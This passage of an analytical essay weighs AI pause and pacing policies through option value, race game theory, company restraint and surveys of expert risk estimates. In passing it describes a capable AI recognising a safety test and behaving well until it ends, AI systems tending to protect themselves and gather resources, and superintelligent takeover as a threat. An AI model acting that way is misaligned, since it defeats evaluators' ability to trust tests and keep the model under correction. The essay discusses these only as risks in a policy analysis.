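All of these figures come from forecasting models, and Lifland stresses that those for the longer wait are very uncertain. Both waiting periods would also have to apply to every new model, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day one only as an experiment.

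By Gan's figures, a three-day delay at the start of the scenario would lower a 75 percent risk by about 0.3 percentage points. That would be a small reduction, though a large one for so short a delay. The main benefit may come from how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If it makes its next model harder to steal and better aligned, the risk could fall by much more than it would from three days of waiting alone. Someone judging the decision therefore needs to know what the company did with the time.

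Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants to slow down but opposes a full pause, partly because of authoritarian rivals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Larsen and Dean likewise expect the year gained from their proposal to be too short to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting.

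Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Evidence that a year or two of safety work achieves very little should therefore make him more inclined to stop, even if his estimate of the danger stayed the same.

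## What waiting can teach, and which choices cannot be undone

Amodei's promise to stop if nobody can build AI safely assumes that he would find out in time. People who hold off this year can still build next year, but nobody can undo building a superintelligence that kills everyone. Economists showed in the 1970s that this difference makes the reversible choice more valuable than it first appears.

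### The forest and the ring road

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests, but that planners could still build later if they waited. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they have no aversion to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefit of an activity and justify restricting it.

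The average is misleading because it leaves out what the planners may learn. They may expect to know in five years how much people value the forest, but they can use that knowledge only if the forest is still there. Option value is the extra worth of keeping such a choice open.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) say the effect applies when future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, and people may learn more before they next choose. The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road at all. Other economists had found exceptions for choices of degree, such as how much forest to clear, but Narain and colleagues think genuine exceptions are rare in practice. They also distinguish the effect from risk aversion, so it doesn't depend on the caution in Buchak's theory.

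The effect doesn't make waiting the best choice every time. A delay can still lose more than the information is worth.

### Two people who say 20 percent

Suppose Martin values a good outcome with AI at 100, life without AI at 75 and catastrophe at 0, so his break-even risk is 25 percent. He thinks the risk of building AI is either 2 or 38 percent, depending on something nobody knows yet, such as whether today's alignment methods will work on AI far smarter than people. He considers the two equally likely, so his stated estimate is 20 percent. Building now is worth 80 to him and never building is worth 75, so he should apparently build.

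But suppose a year of testing would show which figure is right. If the risk is 2 percent, he builds and gets an expected value of 98. If it is 38 percent, building is worth only 62, so he chooses life without AI, which is worth 75. The average of 98 and 75 is 86.5, which is 6.5 more than he would get by building now. The tests don't make AI any safer, but his overall risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 1 percent because he builds only if the risk is 2 percent.

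The delay loses him something only if he goes on to build. If the year loses c percent of V, waiting is worth

0.5 × 0.98 × (100 − c) + 0.5 × 75 = 86.5 − 0.49c.

That equals 80 when c is about 13.3. Martin should therefore wait unless a year's delay loses more than 13.3 percent of V. On a person-affecting view, it loses roughly 1 percent.

Nora shares Martin's values and also puts the risk at 20 percent, but she is certain of the figure. Testing would not change her estimate, so waiting is worth 0.8 × (100 − c) to her, which is less than 80 however short the delay. She should therefore build now, unless the delay would also make AI safer. Martin should wait, even though his p(doom) and break-even risk are the same as hers.

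Information is worth having only if it could change what someone does. With Martin's beliefs about the risk, but different break-even risks, the gains before subtracting the cost of delay are:

| Break-even risk | Best choice without testing | Its value | Value with the test result | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never build | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 10% | Never build | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| 20% | Either | 80 | 89 | 9 |
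| 25% | Build now | 80 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| 30% | Build now | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| 40% or more | Build now | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Someone who accepts the 97 percent break-even risk from Bostrom's simplest model would build whether the risk is 2 or 38 percent, so they gain nothing from finding out which it is. Someone with a break-even risk of 10 percent would refuse to build today but should still want the tests, because a good result would change their mind. For that person, option value is a reason to prefer a pause to a permanent ban.

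### Tests that can be wrong

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test is right 80 percent of the time, a "dangerous" result raises Martin's estimate to 30.8 percent and a "safe" result lowers it to 9.2 percent. He would still act on the result, but his gain shrinks from 6.5 to 2.9. If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, a "dangerous" result raises his estimate to 23.6 percent. That is still below his break-even risk, so he would build regardless of the result, and the year of testing would be wasted. The test is useful to him only if it is right more than about 64 percent of the time.

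In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Such tools would also make a pause more valuable, because people would be more likely to learn something from it. But a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and if dangerous systems always pass, Martin learns nothing from a pass.

### Will the answer come in time?

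Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, doesn't expect anyone to resolve several basic disagreements about AI and its safety while there is still time to change course. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. He thinks it about as likely as not that superintelligence will kill everyone, but says the figure isn't precise and reflects those disagreements. He therefore wants governments and companies to act under uncertainty and pause development now. In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, he predicted full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

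There is good reason to expect the evidence to arrive late. People can usually judge and correct a model's work while the model is less capable than they are. More capable models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors, and success with weaker models may be little evidence of how the stronger ones will turn out.

Irving's argument is strong against people who want companies to carry on until the disagreements are settled, but less helpful to someone who wants a pause for its option value. If nobody can settle the disagreements without building the dangerous system, a pause won't settle them either. Irving can still defend a pause on other grounds. At a risk of 50 percent, Martin should refuse to build even if he expects to learn nothing, and a pause also gives researchers time for safety work. But if Martin's estimate were a firm 20 percent, like Nora's, the fact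 that evidence would arrive late would not by itself give him a reason to stop.

Martin also has a third option, which is to let development continue and stop it if the evidence turns out badly. This is worth

80 + 6.5 × (chance that the answer arrives, and people act on it, in time).

Suppose a year's pause would lose 1 percent of V. If the pause were certain to produce the answer, it would be worth 86.0, and carrying on would be better only if the chance of learning the answer in time without a pause were above 92 percent. If the pause could teach nothing, because only stronger models can reveal the answer, it would be worth 79.2, and carrying on would be better whatever that chance was. If that chance were 50 percent, pausing would be better as long as it had at least a 60 percent chance of producing the answer.

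People who agree on all the values and on the 20 percent probability of catastrophe can still disagree about an immediate pause because they expect evidence to come from different sources. Someone who expects it from careful study of today's models should be much keener to pause than someone who expects it from the next generation of models.

### Can people undo a pause?

The argument from option value treats a pause as the reversible choice. Some past halts were temporary, and others have lasted. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed after settling on safety rules the following year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union started again in 1961, but two years later all three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space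 that is still in force.

A pause is worth less if it might become permanent, but it can still be worthwhile when that risk is substantial. If a permanent pause would leave Martin with life without AI, which he values at 75, his year of testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of permanence is below about 55 percent. If his break-even risk were 30 percent, he should accept a chance of at most 26 percent. The more people expect from AI, the more they should worry about a pause becoming permanent.

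Making a pause enforceable may also make it harder to reverse. If researchers keep improving chips and algorithms, ever smaller groups will be able to train dangerous systems, and inspectors will need more intrusive powers to find them. Governments could ban the improvements too, which would require less surveillance. But a years-long ban on better chips might dismantle much of the chip industry, and nobody could rebuild it quickly if the tests went well.

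If companies keep buying chips during a looser pause, they can rush ahead when it ends. Besides the effects on risk that Gan calculated, such a rush would skip intermediate models that people might have learned from. A country that pauses while its rivals continue can also lose a lead that it can't easily recover.

### Stopping on a signal

A conditional pause is an attempt to keep the option of stopping without using it yet. Development continues until a danger sign appears, such as a model that can do most of what it would take to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Development then stops until the developer can show that it has dealt with the danger.

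Like Bostrom, supporters of a conditional pause think pausing later would be more productive. They also think more people would agree to a conditional pause. Someone who considers extinction far-fetched can still accept that nobody should build a system shown to be very dangerous, and they give up nothing today by agreeing. If evidence of danger convinces the public, the pause might also last longer than any that governments could impose now.

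The main objection is that the signal may come too late or not at all. Tests can miss a danger, companies have a motive to pass them, and people may no longer be willing to stop when the time comes. Stopping also takes time. The forum essay *Stop AI now* describes the American government deciding to act, reaching a deal with China and a few others, and then bringing in the rest of the world. If superintelligence is two to three years away and a treaty takes 18 months, the signal has to come within the next six to 18 months.

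An immediate pause avoids that danger, and it is simpler to explain and harder for companies to game. But it gives up whatever we would have learned from the next models, and it may use up the public's patience too early, as Bostrom warned. Some people who prefer an immediate worldwide pause in principle still campaign for conditional ones, because they expect a hasty national ban to have too many loopholes.

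Much of the first objection concerns late signals, so supporters of a conditional pause can answer it by choosing an early one. In Martin's example, a false alarm that delays safe AI by a year loses him about 1 point, while a missed alarm loses him 13 (75 minus 62), so he should accept up to 13 false alarms to avoid one miss. Governments could also negotiate the treaty before the signal comes, so that they would only have to stop development when it did. Someone who doubts that governments would do this, or that any test could detect the danger, has a good reason to want the pause now.

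### When harm shows itself without use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning whether the technology is dangerous. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a disastrous flaw. If the flaw comes to light, some industries that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer more damage the more capable the technology has become.

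An industry should switch to AI when its extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance per year of a disaster, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the value of everything it would then lose. The industries with the least to lose should therefore switch first. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology has the flaw, so adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

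In the numerical example, people initially put the probability of a flaw at 20 percent, and a flaw takes 20 years on average to appear. When it does, half the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

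A better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, for two reasons. First, its potential damage also grows faster. Second, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. The impersonal view supports long delays for a similar reason.

By the paper's formula, the first industry should switch after about 18 years in the slower case. By then the probability of a flaw has fallen from 20 to about 9 percent, although nobody has used the technology, because the model assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone adopts it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation but much less so for superintelligence, since years in which nobody builds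 one are poor evidence that it would be safe. The model also measures damage as lost output and assumes that society survives the disaster, so its figures of 40 and 60 years don't indicate how long an AI pause should last.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harms by using AI. This generally favours faster adoption, and more so if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that the regulator either approve an algorithm at once or require a limited trial and then decide whether to release or withdraw it.

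All of this assumes that the trial does not cause a catastrophe. Suppose Martin can learn whether the risk is 2 or 38 percent only by building a weaker system, which might cause one. He should build it if the chance that the weaker system causes a catastrophe is below 7.5 percent. If a year's pause would give him the same answer and lose 1 percent of V, that limit drops to 0.6 percent. Gans's argument therefore holds for a chatbot in schools, but it holds for superintelligence only if there are safe smaller steps that resemble the final one.

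### A speed limit that changes with the news

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal something about the technology. The firm can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harms or gains more from success than society does.

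They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each point, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may go slower without penalty. For example, a regulator might let companies double the computing power behind their largest model each year, allow more if test results are reassuring, and allow no increase if they are alarming.

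Their first theorem is that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however reckless the model allows its preferences to be. The regulator can do no better against a firm with no private information, because the limit already makes the firm follow the regulator's best path. If a firm with private information chooses to go slower than the limit allows, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something soon. Society would then want to slow down too, since the firm is more eager to take risks than society is.

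The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters for pauses, because a government that promises to lift one after two years may then prefer to keep it. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. It noted that the laboratories best placed to learn about the dangers often disagree with regulators and so have little incentive to report what they believe.

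Neither theorem determines how strict the limit should be. A regulator with Martin's beliefs would allow no increase until the test results came in, while one with Nora's would set no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and companies have learned a lot by scaling up. The second reason is better, because even if there had been a 10 percent chance of disaster in those three years, there would still have been a 90 percent chance of no disaster.

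The model also has only one firm, and the regulator can see how far that firm has scaled and stop it from going further. With several firms in several countries, a regulator that slows the firms in its own country may learn about the danger from an accident at a foreign firm.

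## Rivals, and the gap between the best policy and the feasible one

A regulator can stop AI development at the companies under its authority, but no single company or government can stop it worldwide. People who think a worldwide halt would be best therefore also have to decide what they want if the rest of the world continues.

Suppose Olivia and Peter run the only two companies that could build superintelligence. Olivia puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent if both race, 19 percent if only one of them stops, and 5 percent if both stop until researchers know how to build it more safely. By the delay formula, she should accept a joint halt that loses up to 15.8 percent of V. If she stops alone, the risk falls by only one percentage point, because Peter builds much the same system.

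One percentage point still amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so Olivia should close her company if closing it has no other downside. But she may lose her influence over what happens next. If Peter would never follow her example, and a treaty is possible only while she stays in business, she should stay in business as long as doing so gives a treaty more than a one in 15 chance.

Suppose instead that Peter is less careful than Olivia and would lead unopposed if she stopped, so she puts the risk after stopping alone at 23 percent rather than 19. Stopping alone would then be a mistake even if she gave up nothing by doing it, while a treaty would still lower the risk by 15 percentage points. She could even accept a treaty that Peter might secretly break. If a broken treaty also meant a 23 percent risk, signing would lower the risk as long as the chance of cheating was below 83 percent, leaving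 aside any losses from delay.

Olivia can also ask Peter to stop unilaterally without being a hypocrite, because that would leave the more careful company in front. She might put the risk in that case at 14 percent.

Paul Christiano held a similar pair of views in 2023. He wrote that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could lower it much further with a long, enforced, global pause. He nevertheless backed scaling policies, which companies might adopt in the world as it is. Under these policies, a company states what safeguards it must have before it develops more capable models. Quoting only one of these views makes him look either much more or much less worried than he was.

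### Prizes for arriving first

Companies also care about profits. Suppose the leading company will win a large prize, and Olivia and Peter have equal chances if both race or both stop. If only one races, that company wins. Going back to the 19 percent figure, and ignoring the cost of delay, a company that cares only about the prize can expect these shares of it:

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
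| Company races | 40% | 81% |
| Company stops | 0% | 47.5% |

Racing is better for the company whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if Olivia also values staying alive. When survival is worth between 2.4 and 40 times the prize to her, she should stop if Peter stops and race if he races. Below that range she should always race, and above it she should stop even if he doesn't. In the middle range, neither wants to race while the other stops, but they lack assurance that the other will stop.

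*Racing to Ruin* starts with two chief executives who seemed to be in this position. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination hard, given that Hassabis, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all say AI poses a huge risk and could talk to each other. The question is fair for American companies, but the four don't control Chinese ones, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree on.

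### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams racing to build AI are tempted to skimp on safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

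They then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. If n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
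|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. A company that believes a rival's AI would be almost as bad as extinction has an enmity close to 1, so holding that belief adds to the danger. Knowing rivals' positions also adds to it, because a leading team cuts its precautions to stay ahead when it knows a rival is close behind.

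Teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another. When companies can respond, some kinds of knowledge can help end the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, the race ends at a definite point whenever the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. A firm can stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

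If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Firms will also race to disaster if each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops, even if both would otherwise have stopped. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first.

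Their later paper lets firms slow down as well as stop. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by about 6, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, the formulas give three cases:

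- Below a hazard of 2 percent a year, the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between 2 and 5 percent, racing and keeping to the pace of safety research are both equilibria. Both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- Above 5 percent, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety still is.

Greater danger therefore makes voluntary restraint easier. Chief executives who believe the hazard is 1 percent a year will race unless a treaty or a law restrains them, even though that may be far more risk than the public would accept. In the model, firms also keep racing if safety research is already too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

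*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that greater danger doesn't deter anyone. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe costs every player the same whoever causes it, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of each player's choice. The same is true for Olivia if stopping alone leaves the risk at exactly 20 percent, because stopping first then can't improve her chances of survival, however much she values it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms in a large enough market will race even when building the AI has a negative expected value.

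### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race using the scenario from Gan's earlier papers. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5. Each company creates a third of the danger.

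| Arrangement | Time to the final model | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops, and the others respond | Varies by company | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay AI by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row serves only the companies' joint interest and leaves out customers and the lives of everyone else. Even so, it would cut the share of computing power spent on capabilities from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause.

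Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and the common rule to the prize. But he assumed that companies would race at this speed and then calculated how strong the competition must be to explain that speed. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that competition causes the race. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and competition explains less than half of the difference on average.

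He emphasises that one company's restraint achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule would. But it still lowers the risk by 18 points, which would justify an enormous sacrifice. About 14 of those points come directly from the assumption that each company creates a third of the danger, and the rest come from rivals, who slow down somewhat when one competitor drops out. In *Racing to Ruin*, where only the leader's technology matters, a company that stops while its rival continues removes none of the danger directly. The case for stopping alone therefore depends partly on whether the danger adds up across companies or comes only from the leader. Accidents with stolen or badly supervised models could add up, but a takeover by a superintelligence would require only one company to build it.

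In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace, though the audits could still make the models safer.

### Going first

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view that companies which believe in the danger should stop at once, whatever their rivals do. He calls this view "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His first choice is a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants careful companies to be ahead, so that they can stop together for as long as their lead lasts, study alignment using systems on the brink of superintelligence, and release a safer one just before a reckless competitor catches up. A careful company that stops now gives up this fallback.

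In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited stop, in which a company would halt capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed.

In the case where Peter is less careful, stopping for good lowers the expected risk only if the chance that he follows is above one in six. If Olivia could resume after a failed attempt with a smaller lead and a 21 percent risk, a temporary stop would be worthwhile if the chance that he follows is above one in 16. She could therefore reasonably try a temporary stop even if she thinks Peter will probably ignore her.

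Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. Under his own plan, the company would have to make a similar judgement about whether anyone had followed. A mistake would either restart a race that was ending or prolong a pause that had failed.

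### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

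His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports that step because, in its model, the longer firms can hide their progress, the harder it is for them to sustain a safe pace.

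In his November essay, Amodei called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. The first reason counts against an American pause, but not against one that those states also observe. The other two would also count against a worldwide pause, which is hard to reconcile with what he said at Davos in January. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant at Davos only that he would prefer everyone to go more slowly.

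Lifland, responding for the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and the United States to use the time to seek a deal with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he wants American companies to resume as slowly as they can without losing to it.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Both want outside evaluators and mandatory tests, both want talks with China, and neither would let China win the race. They part on three beliefs:

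- Lifland reads Amodei as believing that slowing down in the United States would probably be enough to make the risk very small. The many years that Lifland thinks this would take are much longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international deal probably necessary.
- Lifland expects an early pause to show China that America is serious. Amodei treats agreement with authoritarian governments as something to attempt as far as possible, without stopping first.
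- They probably also disagree about what America would lose if it paused and the talks failed. Lifland considers that loss worth risking, while Amodei makes keeping authoritarian states from arriving first a condition of everything else.

The choice between pausing and pacing can depend heavily on the first belief. Suppose that only a pause could bring about a deal, that a deal would leave a 5 percent risk, and that a pause followed by failed talks would leave 20 percent because America had lost part of its lead. Someone who thinks pacing alone would leave a 15 percent risk should pause if the chance of a deal is above one in three. Someone who thinks pacing would leave 6 percent should pause only if the chance is above 93 percent. If both put the chance at 50 percent, they would want opposite policies despite agreeing about China.

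*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts that the risk can be very small but doesn't argue for it. Gan's results suggest that the size of the risk depends on how companies use the time gained by a delay. A shared rule that delays AI by a year leaves a 47 percent risk if companies keep spending 5 percent of their computing power on safety, but at most about 8 percent if Gan's earlier plan to learn first and develop afterwards works. Lifland could reply that 8 percent is not very small.

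The claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous also needs an argument. Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should expect the American government to control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. If it couldn't, America would gain little by beating China to that AI.

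The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, pacing shrinks America's lead by less than it seems to.

### "If I don't build it, someone worse will"

Many people who work at AI companies justify their work by saying that somebody less careful would take their place. The argument is valid if the replacement would be significantly more dangerous, and if joining the race makes the whole race more dangerous by no more than that difference.

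Suppose Quentin is thinking of founding a careful AI company. Without it, he puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. With it, he expects a 40 percent chance that his company will lead, in which case the risk would be 15 percent. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 21 percent. But his company will also attract investment, publish ideas and frighten its competitors into moving faster. If these effects raise the risk by more than four points, whoever leads, he should stay out.

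His estimate of his own carefulness matters just as much. If the risk under his leadership would be 22 percent instead of 15, his company removes only 1.2 points of risk, and even a slight acceleration would cancel the benefit. He has strong motives to believe the lower figure, since it lets him have the money and the interesting work with a clear conscience.

His rivals have the same motives. If five founders each believe their own company would be the safest, at most one of them can be right, but the argument persuades all five to join. If they are equally careful, none of them has displaced a less careful company, and the world has five companies racing instead of none. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects to Alexander's fallback plan on similar grounds. It argues that openly nationalist technologists and worried safety researchers use very different language, but both conclude that they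 are the good guys and so should build powerful AI first.

Even so, some companies may be right that they are safer than their rivals. Quentin could ask people with no stake in his company to compare it with its rivals, and say in advance what evidence would make him close it.

An engineer considering a job at such a company should compare themselves with whoever would get the job instead. If the two are equally careful and good at the work, the replacement argument gives no reason to take the job, but it also suggests that refusing would achieve little.

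Amodei argues that Anthropic should lower the risk by setting an example that rivals copy, not by rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He hopes that this and similar pressures will make the world safer than it would be without Anthropic.

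The story about recruits is some evidence that good practices spread, but the claim also depends on how much faster AI has advanced because Anthropic exists, which the story doesn't show. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He says a company can also set an example from behind, but thinks a leader has more influence on other companies. Anthropic's case for staying at the front rather than a few months behind therefore depends only on whether that extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the practices rivals copy may be far from good enough.

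### Laws with dangers of their own

Enforcing a worldwide halt would take an agency with intrusive powers. A government could misuse those powers to suppress its opponents, or keep the most capable AI for itself.

Suppose Rosa puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 percent and Sam puts it at 80. They agree that such an agency would halve that risk. They also agree that, if the world avoided an AI catastrophe, the agency's powers would have an 8 percent chance of leading to a permanent tyranny, which both consider as bad as extinction. The agency would therefore lower the total risk from 80 to about 45 percent by Sam's estimate, but raise it from 10 to 12.6 percent by Rosa's. Sam should campaign for the agency, and Rosa might reasonably campaign for a law that forbids governments to set one up.

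In this example the probability of catastrophe does settle the question, because Rosa and Sam agree about everything else. Anyone who shares their other beliefs should support the agency if they put the risk from AI above about 15 percent.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about excessive regulation. She thinks it would mostly slow AI down by accident, a tiny loss compared with letting dangerous AI go ahead. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget a technology with such large benefits. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again.

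If Grace is right, the chance of permanent harm from the agency might be 1 percent instead of 8, and anyone who put the risk from AI above 2 percent should support the agency. Her reply is convincing about delay but less so about tyranny, since people who want to end a tyranny may be unable to. Fudenberg and Koh mention another worry, that regulation might mainly protect the largest companies' profits. That would be a drawback of the law but hardly a catastrophe, so it belongs with lost growth and delayed cures.

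Rosa objects to the agency's powers, so she might accept a differently designed one. If courts, several governments and outside inspectors oversaw it, and this halved the chance of tyranny to 4 percent, the agency would be worthwhile at any AI risk above 7.7 percent. Rosa puts that risk at 10 percent, so she should then join Sam in supporting it.

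## How stated estimates compare with the policies people advocate

Rosa and Sam are easy to judge because an invented example can specify everything they believe. Real people usually publish a probability and a policy, but not how much they think the policy would lower the risk or how serious its downsides would be. So a policy that seems too weak or too strong for the stated probability rarely proves a contradiction, but it does show what else the person would have to believe for the two to be consistent.

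### Worry and timing among AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could answer never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. They also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

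When experts wanted AGI built was related to their beliefs about control. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI gave it 1.8. Field also found that preferred timing correlated strongly with beliefs about how serious the risk is. This is roughly what one would expect if the experts' views were coherent, because a reliable off switch would make AI less dangerous however fast it was developed.

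Familiarity with safety research mattered less. Field asked experts about the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the tendency Häggström described for AI systems to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their goals. The better experts knew the term, the less they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Field suspects that many sceptics haven't read the research, but people who already worry about AI may also read more about it.

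The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and only 87 got as far as the last third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the work. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so the ratings probably come from seven people. Field reports no numerical probabilities of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether people who say 30 percent want different policies from people who say 5 percent.

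A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024), collected numerical estimates in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15 percent of those contacted. Their median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The means ranged from 14 to 19 percent.

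They also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future:

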